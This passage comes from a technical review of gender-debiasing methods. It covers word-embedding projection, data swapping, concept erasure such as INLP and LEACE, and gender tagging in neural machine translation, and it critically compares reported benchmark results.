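L_f uses a small network to estimate how feminine a word is from its new vector. It penalizes estimates far from 1 for feminine words and far from 0 for all others. L_m does the same for masculine words. L_g works like GN-GloVe's neutrality penalty, applied to the neutral and stereotyped words. L_r measures how badly the decoder recovers the original vectors.

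Kaneko and Bollegala chose the weights using a small set of held-out words, settling on 1 for L_r and 0.0001 for each of the others. With these weights, the new vectors should preserve the old ones very faithfully, including their stereotypes. Kolling and colleagues found that they did. Almost every word they examined had nearly the same neighbours as in GloVe.

The SemBias scores support the same conclusion. Re-encoding GloVe reduced the share of stereotyped answers from 10.9% to 8.0%, but an autoencoder trained without any of the gender terms reduced it to 8.2%, so nearly all of the small improvement came from the re-encoding itself. WEAT's career–family effect stayed at 1.81. Kaneko and Bollegala got their best SemBias score, 98.4%, by re-encoding GN-GloVe, but in the coreference rerun this combination had a larger gap than GN-GloVe alone (15.0 against 12.0).

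The vectors kept most of their quality, with accuracy on the standard analogies falling from 70.3% to 69.9%. On the six balanced similarity benchmarks, re-encoded GloVe scored lower than plain GloVe on five and tied on the other. Kaneko and Bollegala's claim that their method gave the best results on all six could apply only to the version that started from GN-GloVe, and that version came last on one of them.

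### Swapping gendered words and names

Another approach changes the training text rather than the training program. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) call it counterfactual data augmentation in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They copy the text, swap every gendered word in the copy for its counterpart, and train on both versions. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" then appears alongside "The man cleaned the kitchen".

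This might work because it evens out how often each neutral word occurs near "he" and "she". Suppose "nurse" occurs near "she" 30 times and near "he" 10 times. The swapped copy reverses these counts, so "nurse" occurs near each word 40 times in the combined text. The counts then no longer lead the program to place "nurse" nearer to one than to the other.

Grammar and names complicate the swap. "Her" has to become "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, so the program must first label the parts of speech. Lu and colleagues also left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth".

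They applied the swap to the training text of a coreference system and measured how much more strongly the system linked occupations to one pronoun than to the other. This bias fell by 66% with swapping, by 32% with hard-debiased embeddings and by 83% with both, while accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original. But they used the same kind of swap to create their test sentences, so the comparison favours swapping.

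Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, noticed that the exception for names can backfire. In "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", "he" refers to Tom, so the copy is identical to the original. The corpus now contains the association between "he" and "executive" twice. They made two changes:

- They swapped names as well, using fixed pairs of names from US Social Security records.
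- They swapped the words in each document with a probability of one half and kept only one version of it. This avoids doubling the text, which gives almost every word an even count and could affect the vectors in unpredictable ways.

The pairing matched 2,500 female names with 2,500 male ones by how common each name is and how strongly it belongs to one gender. If "Taylor", which many women and men have, were paired with "John", the program would rename some men called Taylor to "John" while changing their pronouns to "she". If "James" were paired with the rare name "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear almost entirely in passages written about men.

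Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec on newswire text (the Gigaword corpus) and on Wikipedia, and compared their method with the original swap and with hard debiasing using two gender directions. These are the WEAT effect sizes:

| Method | Gigaword: maths / arts | Gigaword: science / arts | Gigaword: career / family | Wikipedia: maths / arts | Wikipedia: science / arts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
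| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Swapping words, text doubled | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Swapping words and names, text not doubled | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Hard debiasing | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

Swapping names clearly helped, but the effects on Wikipedia remained large, and hard debiasing did slightly better on most tests. Hard debiasing should do well on WEAT, since it removes gender along a direction and WEAT measures closeness to gendered words.

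Swapping reduces indirect bias more than hard debiasing does. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean in the original vectors and used a program to sort them into two clusters. They then measured how well the clusters matched the words' original leans. Swapping words and names reduced this match by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing with the same list of names reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the longer list doesn't explain the difference.

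But much of the indirect bias survived. A classifier trained on some of the words that had leaned male or female could still predict which way the others had leaned, with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia. Swapping changes how often "nurse" and "receptionist" occur near gendered words, but they still share many other contexts, such as offices and appointments. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that some of these associations, like the one between "engineer" and "car", may have little to do with gender and shouldn't be removed.

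Swapping also preserved legitimate gender information better than hard debiasing did. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the best version of hard debiasing raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1% on Gigaword and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia, while swapping slightly lowered it. Word-similarity scores fell by at most 0.006 with either list of swaps.

The method's main limitation is that it needs pairs. "Uterus" and "breastfeed" have no male counterparts. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word and could strengthen its association with men. Pairs also leave out people who are neither women nor men. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that swapping names could reduce racial bias too, but expect suitable pairs to be hard to find.

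### Training on gender-neutral text

A more radical edit removes gendered words instead of balancing them. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) used a program to edit about 250 million words and punctuation marks of web text, news and Wikipedia. It replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and swapped 91 gendered nouns for neutral ones. In "As a fireman, Zachary is always ready to help people", for example, "fireman" became "firefighter". Bartl and Leavy trained word2vec on both the original and the rewritten text, and also hard-debiased the vectors from the original text.

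They report that all five WEAT tests of gender showed less bias after rewriting. That is true of the raw test statistic, which depends on the absolute size of the cosines. The effect sizes are more mixed:

| Test | Original text | Rewritten text | Hard debiasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career / family | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| Mathematics / arts | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| Science / arts | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
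| Male / female professions | 1.49 | 1.48 | 0.42 |
| Computer science / childcare | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.97 |

Only the last test's effect size fell substantially after rewriting, and two effect sizes rose. A classifier's accuracy at telling stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones also fell only slightly, from 98% to 96%.

The small effect suggests that the stereotypes don't depend on pronouns alone. With nearly all gendered pronouns gone, the program could still learn gender associations from names, from words such as "mother" that the rewriting kept, and from the topics that writers associate with women and men. The success of swapping names supports this explanation.

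Unlike swapping, Bartl and Leavy's approach leaves hardly any examples of "he" and "she" in the corpus, so the embedding can't learn useful vectors for them. To avoid this, Bartl and Leavy suggest rewriting only some of the pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general. The quality of the other vectors barely changed, with word similarity scores falling by at most 0.01.

### The same edits in language models

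Researchers have since applied both kinds of edit to contextual models, which take much more computation to train from scratch. Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a small amount of new text, takes less. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024), Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned GPT-2, RoBERTa and PHI-1.5 on about half a million words of gender-neutral text, using four combinations of text and training time for each model.

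One benchmark counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart. All 12 results fell from the original score, mostly towards the ideal of 50%. On another benchmark, which uses sentences from Reddit, 10 of the 12 results showed more gender bias than before. Bartl and Leavy conclude that stereotyping fell overall, but the evidence for that is weak because the two benchmarks disagree so much.

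In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made training from scratch practical by using small models related to BERT, which take about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor instead of more than 500. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first, but after longer training it performed almost as well as one trained on the original text and showed clearly less bias. When they instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, performance fell just as much but bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias came from the swapping, not the extra text.

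## How much of the stereotype survives removal?

Much of the stereotype survives both hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. Words that share a stereotype stay close to one another even when they are no longer closer to "he" or "she", so a program can still predict which gender most of them were previously associated with. Later methods remove more of this information but sometimes degrade the rest of the embedding. Some of what remains may be ordinary meaning, since words that share a stereotype often share a topic.

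### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined the hard-debiased Google News vectors and the GN-GloVe vectors, which have a coordinate reserved for gender. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the others female or male according to which gender they leaned towards in ordinary vectors. Then they tested whether a program could recover these labels from the debiased vectors.

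"Lipstick on a Pig" took the 500 words that leaned most strongly female before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly male, and used a clustering program to sort them into two groups by similarity. The program didn't see the female and male labels, so a match of about 50% would mean that no gender information was left. The groups matched the labels 92.5% of the time after hard debiasing and 85.6% of the time in GN-GloVe.

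A classifier trained on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean predicted the former lean of 4,000 other such words with 88.9% accuracy after hard debiasing and 96.5% in GN-GloVe.

A stereotype can also survive in a word's neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned towards a given gender. After debiasing, this share still correlated strongly with the word's own original lean.

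| Test | Google News, original | Hard debiasing | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering 1,000 words (accuracy) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 words (accuracy) | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbours and original lean, all words (correlation) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neighbours and original lean, occupations (correlation) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

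Finally, they repeated three WEAT tests, using first names to represent women and men. Gender remained significantly associated with career versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts in both sets of vectors. The weakest result was for science after hard debiasing (p = 0.047). A p-value doesn't show how much an association shrank, but Wang and colleagues later reported effect sizes for word2vec. Hard debiasing reduced them from 1.89 to 1.80 for careers, from 1.82 to 1.57 for mathematics and from 1.57 to 0.83 for science.

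The clustering percentages vary between papers. When Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test as Gonen and Goldberg with the same number of words, the match was 74% for hard-debiased word2vec and 100% for GN-GloVe, reversing the order Gonen and Goldberg found. The papers probably used different word lists, since Gonen and Goldberg dropped all words with capital letters, digits or punctuation. Both papers show that gender can still be recovered, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much of it is left.

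### Why removing one direction changes so little

Hard debiasing removes one direction out of 300. Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.50 and each has a component of 0.1 along the gender direction g, slightly more than the average for occupations in the Google News vectors. By the same calculation as for β, removing g lowers their cosine only to 0.49 / 0.99, or 0.495. Even if both components were 0.3, the cosine would fall only to 0.45. Most pairs of neutral words therefore stay about as similar as before, and words that formed a group before debiasing still do.

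The groups line up with gender because female-leaning and male-leaning words differ along other directions besides the gender direction. If writers mention women more often in articles about fashion and men more often in articles about sport, the two sets of words will also differ along whatever directions separate fashion from sport. Removing g leaves those differences in place. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

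In a compatible result, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, removing the bias subspace is equivalent to training on a corpus that is unbiased with respect to the chosen seed pairs. This is a strong guarantee for seed pairs such as "he" and "she", but it doesn't cover gendered words outside the list.

### A CV classifier that never sees "he" or "she"

Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is more likely to come from associations among neutral words than from a link to "he" or "she". For example, a program trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men might learn to mark down CVs that mention "receptionist". If "hairdresser" has a similar vector, the program would probably also mark down CVs that mention it, even if the word never appeared in the training data. Making both words equally distant from "he" and "she" wouldn't prevent this.

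Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested part of this argument on 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched each man's CV with that of a woman with similar experience, education and skills, then trained programs to predict the applicant's gender. Each program's score was how often it could tell which CV was the woman's, given one randomly chosen CV from each gender, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

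A language model called BigBird still scored 0.82 at predicting applicants' gender after names, contact details, gendered words and hobbies were removed. It used clues such as "ballet" and "Wellesley" for women and "forklift" and "scout" for men. A simpler classifier that used word2vec vectors scored 0.68, and switching to hard-debiased vectors lowered this only to 0.67.

Deleting the most predictive words worked better. Parasurama and Sedoc could lower BigBird's score to about 0.7 before a separate screening program became worse at predicting which applicants got a callback. But they didn't retrain BigBird after the deletions, and a retrained model might have found other clues. The experiment also measures only whether a model can detect gender. A screening program would use gender only if something caused it to, such as biased decisions in its training data.

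### Removing word frequency first

Wang and colleagues suspected that hard debiasing works poorly because word frequency distorts the gender direction. To test this, they duplicated the sentences containing "boy" in a corpus and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other gender difference vectors also changed.

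Wang and colleagues' method, Double-Hard Debias, removes one extra direction before the usual hard debiasing. Earlier research had found that the directions in which word vectors vary most tend to encode word frequency. Wang and colleagues removed each of these directions in turn, hard-debiased the result and clustered 500 female-leaning and 500 male-leaning words. They chose the direction whose removal made the clusters match gender least, which was the one with the second-most variance in GloVe and the eighth-most in word2vec.

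| Words from each gender | GloVe, hard debiasing | GloVe, Double-Hard | word2vec, hard debiasing | word2vec, Double-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 59.0% | 51.5% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| 500 | 62.1% | 55.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 68.1% | 59.5% | 79.8% | 56.7% |

Double-Hard Debias brought the clustering close to chance, but Wang and colleagues had used the same test to choose which direction to remove. The results for 1,000 words per gender are more convincing because half of those words were not used to make that choice. On WEAT, the method was hardly better than ordinary hard debiasing. The career–family effect in GloVe was 1.53 with Double-Hard Debias and 1.55 with hard debiasing.

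The best evidence for Double-Hard Debias comes from coreference resolution, which wasn't used to choose the direction to remove. On the harder WinoBias sentences, the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped cases was 7.7 points with Double-Hard Debias and 19.7 with ordinary hard debiasing. It is less certain that the improvement comes from removing word frequency. The direction is chosen because removing it reduces clustering by gender, so it may encode a topic that correlates with gender instead.

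### Removing directions until a classifier fails

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which uses classifiers to find the directions to remove. INLP trains a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of a word's coordinates, to predict the word's gender lean. It then removes the direction the classifier relied on, much as hard debiasing removes the gender direction. It trains another classifier on the new vectors, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict gender lean better than chance.

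Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe, using 7,500 each of female-leaning, male-leaning and neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of removing learned directions lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7%.

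After INLP, the words no longer clustered by gender, and the three WEAT results were no longer statistically significant. But a small neural network, which can detect nonlinear patterns, still predicted the words' original gender lean with 85.0% accuracy. For occupations, the correlation between neighbour-based bias and the original lean fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

INLP removes far more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaced INLP's many rounds with a single step, mean projection, which removes the direction between the average female-leaning vector and the average male-leaning one. With neutral words as a third group, mean projection removes two directions. Linear classifiers recovered gender no better than after INLP, a neural network recovered it slightly less often (81.6%), and the neighbour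 correlation was about the same.

INLP scored better than mean projection on two of the three WEAT tests and on a word similarity test, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by removing random directions after mean projection. INLP's better WEAT scores therefore came at least partly from deleting arbitrary information, so they are weak evidence that it removes gender more thoroughly.

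### An exact solution for linear classifiers

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if two groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier trained with a standard loss function can do better than giving the same answer every time. It also proves that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better.

One direction of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so two groups with the same average vector get the same average output. With a standard (convex) loss, varying the output around that average can't reduce the expected loss, so a constant output does at least as well.

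The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W whitens the vectors, so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P keeps only the part along the line between the two groups' whitened averages. The formula converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

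*LEACE* tested its method on BERT vectors of short biographies, using a classifier that predicts each person's profession. For each profession, it measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men in that profession. The method reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Most of the improvement disappeared even though no linear classifier could detect gender across the whole dataset.

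Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that hiding gender overall doesn't hide it within a profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) later proved that the two goals conflict. Suppose women and men have the same average vector within nursing and within engineering. If the averages for nurses and engineers differ, and a larger share of women than of men are nurses, the overall averages for women and men must differ. An edit can equalize the averages both overall and within each profession only if it destroys the linear information about who is a nurse.

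He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings, where the same mathematics applies as for text, using pairs of attributes instead of gender and profession. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the hidden attribute among images with the same label in all four models they tested on photographs of faces.

### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

A nonlinear classifier can still separate the two groups of words when their averages are equal. Suppose the female-leaning words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the male-leaning ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier trained in the usual way does no better than chance. A nonlinear classifier that multiplies the two coordinates gets 1 for every female-leaning word and −1 for every male-leaning one.

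This matters in practice because most modern systems are neural networks, which can learn such combinations. One classifier's failure to recover gender is also weak evidence that the information is gone. After INLP, the kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used performed at chance, while the small neural network reached 85% accuracy.

Some newer methods try to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the two groups as hard to tell apart as possible. Users can choose how many dimensions to remove, and removing more hides more gender information but also loses more of the other information.

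In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one neural network to turn an embedding into a vector that is independent of gender, and a second to rebuild the embedding from that vector and the gender. They prove that if both networks succeeded perfectly, no classifier, linear or not, could recover gender from the vector. But training on real data doesn't guarantee perfect success, and the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender. Occupation isn't, because the proportion of women varies between jobs. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did only a little harm.

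*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the information could be hidden as if by encryption.

### Correcting associations between neutral words

The methods above all edit finished vectors. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) proposes correcting the co-occurrence counts before training. It focuses on indirect stereotypes, such as a link between "handsome" and "engineer" that exists only because writers use both words mostly for men.

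In one example, "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If the rate for women is 1, the rate for all engineers is ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1 = 7/3. With equal numbers of women and men, it would be ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. The method therefore multiplies the count for "handsome" near "engineer" by 2 ÷ (7/3), or 6/7. In real text, the program estimates whether a passage is about a woman or a man from the gender associations of the surrounding words.

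George and colleagues trained GloVe ten times with each method and compared theirs with the name-swapping method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues. The first two rows measure associations with gendered words, and the others measure associations with stereotypically masculine and feminine adjectives. These are the median WEAT effect sizes:

| Test | Original | Corrected counts | Swapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
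| Mathematics / arts, gendered words | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.73 |
| Science / arts, gendered words | 0.89 | 0.24 | −0.62 |
| Professions, adjectives | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Mathematics / arts, adjectives | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Science / arts, adjectives | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

Correcting the counts greatly reduced the direct associations, while swapping reversed them. The indirect stereotypes mostly remained after both methods. The results for mathematics and science varied so much between training runs that the small improvements could be noise.

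### Recent tests of projection

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026), Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi removed gender directions one after another from GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The first direction explained about 48% of the variation among the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she", the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%. Removing the first direction brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as the researchers removed more directions.

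As with hard debiasing, the fall in direct bias is nearly automatic. The WEAT results are more informative and agree with Gonen and Goldberg's. Kresin and colleagues also found that each additional removal moved the vectors further and generally changed more of their nearest neighbours. Removing any additional direction moves the vectors further, so we would need a comparison with random directions to tell whether removing gender does more damage than removing those.

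In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025), hard debiasing had the side effect of making a program more likely to classify political words as entertainment, and science words as politics or entertainment. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) found that "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper" were still among the neighbours of "nurse" in word2vec after hard debiasing and after Double-Hard Debias.

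### Do the clusters prove that bias remains?

The clusters show that information about a word's former lean remains, but not that all of it is bias. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) point out that the groups might reflect something else, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with gender stereotypes. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of "chemist", which could count as male by its neighbours simply because it is close to other scientific words that once leaned male, as it should be in any good embedding.

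Gonen and Goldberg's word lists support this objection. The words that had leaned most strongly female included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and those that had leaned most strongly male included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". A program that separated sport from clothing and bodies would sort many of these correctly without using a stereotype. The link between "breastfeeding" and women also isn't merely a stereotype. *OSCaR* (2020) warns that projection can damage valid associations like this, including the one between "pregnant" and "mother".

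George and colleagues note that nobody knows how widely stereotyped words ought to be scattered, because their meanings partly predict their stereotypes. The best result on the clustering test is therefore not necessarily 50%. For some words, meaning and stereotype may be impossible to separate. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* tried to move words away from neighbours they had because of gender, but found that "socialite" depended on such neighbours for much of its meaning.

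Invented words avoid this problem because they have no other meaning. George and colleagues added 32,000 sentences to a corpus, each with a made-up adjective and noun, and gave half the words a feminine stereotype and half a masculine one. In ordinary GloVe, the association between adjectives and nouns of the same stereotype had an effect size of 2.00, the maximum. Correcting the counts reduced it to 1.41. An indirect stereotype can therefore arise without a shared topic, and much of it can remain after correction. The experiment doesn't show how much of the clustering among real words has the same cause.

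For a program that ranks CVs, it may matter less why a word reveals an applicant's gender. A biased program can use the word's ordinary meaning just as well as a stereotype.

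## How does tagging text with the speaker's gender help translation?

A gender tag supplies information that the translation needs and the original sentence lacks. "I am happy" doesn't show whether a woman or a man is speaking, but a French translator has to choose between "je suis heureuse" and "je suis heureux". A translation system that receives the speaker's gender chooses the correct form more often. However, a tag meant for the speaker can also change the words used for other people, and someone has to know the speaker's gender to add the tag.

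Without a tag, the system uses the form that is most common in its training text. Suppose men spoke 67% of that text, and women and men said "I am happy" at the same rate. "Heureux" then has a probability of 0.67 and "heureuse" 0.33. A system that always outputs the likelier form writes "heureux" in every translation, even though women spoke a third of the training text.

Debiasing an embedding can't replace tagging, because no edit to the vectors can recover a speaker's gender when the sentence doesn't indicate it. The two methods are compatible, since debiasing removes gender where it is irrelevant, as in the vector for "nurse", and tagging adds it where grammar requires it, as in the feminine "heureuse".

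### A label before each sentence

Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2018), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, made the first attempt they knew of to give a neural translation system information about the speaker. They matched speeches from the European Parliament with data on the members who gave them, and published the matched data for 20 language pairs. They experimented on the ten pairs with more than 500,000 sentences each, all with English as the source. Men had spoken roughly two-thirds of the sentences.

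The researchers put the word FEMALE or MALE in front of every English sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". The translation system processes the label like any other word and learns during training which word forms tend to go with it. For each language pair, they trained one system with labels and one without, then tested both on 2,000 randomly chosen sentences.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues expected the labels to help most in French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Greek, where adjectives and some verb forms can depend on the speaker's gender. They also included five languages without this kind of agreement, such as German and Finnish, because women and men may choose different words.

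### What BLEU measures

The experiment used BLEU, a standard score that compares a system's output with a human translation called the reference. It calculates what share of the output's single words also appear in the reference (p₁), then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄):

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise. Suppose a ten-word translation matches the reference except for the fifth word. Then 9 of 10 words match, as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 four-word sequences, which gives a score of 66. The score is the same whether the fifth word has the wrong gender ("heureux" instead of "heureuse") or is a correct synonym. A system can therefore get a higher BLEU score without getting more genders right.

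These are the scores for the ten languages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Translation into | Without labels | With labels | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44* |
| Italian | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29* |
| Portuguese | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
| Danish | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31* |
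| Dutch | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |
| German | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Swedish | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
| Finnish | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47* |

The labels clearly helped only in French. Spanish marks the speaker's gender in much the same way, but the Spanish translations didn't improve, and the Finnish ones got significantly worse.

### Did the French gain come from gender agreement?

Vanmassenhove and colleagues predicted that the labels would most improve translations of women's sentences, because the training data contained more speech by men. They tested this on French with separate sets of sentences by women and by men, including sets where the speaker used "I".

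| French test set | Without labels | With labels | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, all sentences | 37.58 | 38.71 | 1.13 |
| Women, all sentences | 37.75 | 38.97 | 1.22 |
| Men, first person | 39.00 | 39.66 | 0.66 |
| Women, first person | 37.32 | 38.57 | 1.25 |

The first-person results fit the prediction, with translations improving nearly twice as much for women as for men. This makes sense if the unlabelled system already used masculine forms for most speakers. The labels corrected some translations for women, such as changing "je suis heureux" to "je suis heureuse". They also helped some men, including one whose title the unlabelled system had translated as "vice-présidente".

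But agreement can't explain most of the French gain. If it did, first-person sentences should have improved much more than other sentences. For women they improved by almost the same amount, and for men they improved less. The general test set, where few sentences say anything about the speaker, had the largest gain. That set mixes women's and men's sentences, so its gain should be roughly 1.13 to 1.22 points. It was 1.44, which suggests that gains can differ by about 0.3 points between samples, as much as the whole improvement in Italian or Danish.

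Vanmassenhove and colleagues say agreement is only part of the explanation and also point to word choice. In one case, the labelled system wrote "plusieurs remarques" (several remarks), matching the reference, while the other system wrote "un nombre de commentaires" (a number of comments), which is also correct but doesn't match. They also found that "crois" (believe) ranked 303rd among the men's most frequent words and 373rd among the women's, while "pense" (think) ranked about the same in both lists.

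This explanation is plausible but not well supported. If women and men in the Parliament choose different words, the labels should also have helped in German, Dutch and Swedish, where scores fell slightly. Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained only one system of each kind per language, so the French result may be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

If word choice does explain the gain, the label could add a stereotype along with the correct grammar. "Croire" expresses more confidence than "penser", so a system that associates "croire" with men could make a woman sound less certain in French than she did in English.

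The labels also didn't fix every agreement error. For example, both systems wrote the masculine "embarassé" for a woman who was embarrassed. Nobody counted the remaining errors, though a count would have tested the method more directly than BLEU did.

### When a sentence mentions two people

A label for a whole sentence can't show that one person in it is a woman and another is a man. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, therefore tagged individual words. They used WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". "She" refers to the developer, so the translation should refer to the developer as a woman, but the sentence doesn't give the designer's gender.

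Saunders and colleagues took finished systems for German and Spanish and trained them a little further on a few hundred simple sentences, which they wrote in several versions. They measured how often the systems gave the first person the correct gender. They also measured how much more often the systems gave the other person the same gender after this training, which they call over-generalization. The "spread" columns show this increase in percentage points.

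| Extra training sentences | German: correct | German: spread | Spanish: correct | Spanish: spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| One person, with "his" or "her" | 82.3% | 27.4 | 66.3% | 29.7 |
| One person, with a tag and "his" or "her" | 81.7% | 26.6 | 69.0% | 26.4 |
| One person, with a tag only | 84.1% | 24.2 | 70.9% | 13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4% | 1.1 | 80.6% | 0.3 |
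| Two tagged people, in a bare list | 80.6% | 2.0 | 83.1% | 8.7 |

Systems trained on sentences about one person still applied the tag to everyone in a sentence, even when the tag was moved to the right word. Training on pairs of people with different tags nearly stopped this, but in German the systems then got the first person's gender right less often. Accuracy alone would not have shown the difference, because a system can score well on WinoMT by giving both people the same gender.

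Saunders and colleagues didn't test whole-sentence labels, so their figures don't show how far Vanmassenhove and colleagues' labels would spread. But a system trained only with such labels has even less information about whom a label describes, since nothing in its input connects the label to a particular person.

General translation quality hardly changed, with BLEU staying within 0.3 points of the original. This was expected, because Saunders and colleagues let the program change only the gender of words in its original translation.

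A language model can supply the tags if the sentence contains a clue, such as a pronoun. When a model was used to identify whom the pronoun referred to, its tags matched the human ones 84% of the time. With these automatic tags, the systems trained on sentences about two people with different tags got 79.9% of the genders right in German and 77.7% in Spanish.

Tags can also mark people who are neither women nor men. Some Spanish speakers use the endings "-e" or "-x" for this instead of "-o" and "-a", but no convention is universal, so Saunders and colleagues used an artificial ending that a later step could replace with a real one. The best Spanish system produced it correctly 56.5% of the time and almost never applied it to the other person in the sentence. The best German system produced it correctly only 27.3% of the time and often applied it to the other person too. The systems had hardly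 any examples to learn from, so these results show that the idea can work but not that it is ready to use.

### Translation by language models

Much of machine translation now uses language models, which still produce masculine forms by default. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested three related models on translation from English into Italian. The first was Llama 2, a general model from 2023. The second was Llama 2 with further training on translation data, and the third was also trained to follow translation instructions.

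When Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they", the first two models translated about 85% of the people as masculine, and the third translated 75% as masculine. Italian traditionally uses the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so these translations aren't necessarily wrong. To test for the clearer error of failing to use a gender clue, the researchers also gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". The models got both sentences right in 13%, 12% and 37% of the pairs, compared with 38.5% for mBART, an older translation system.

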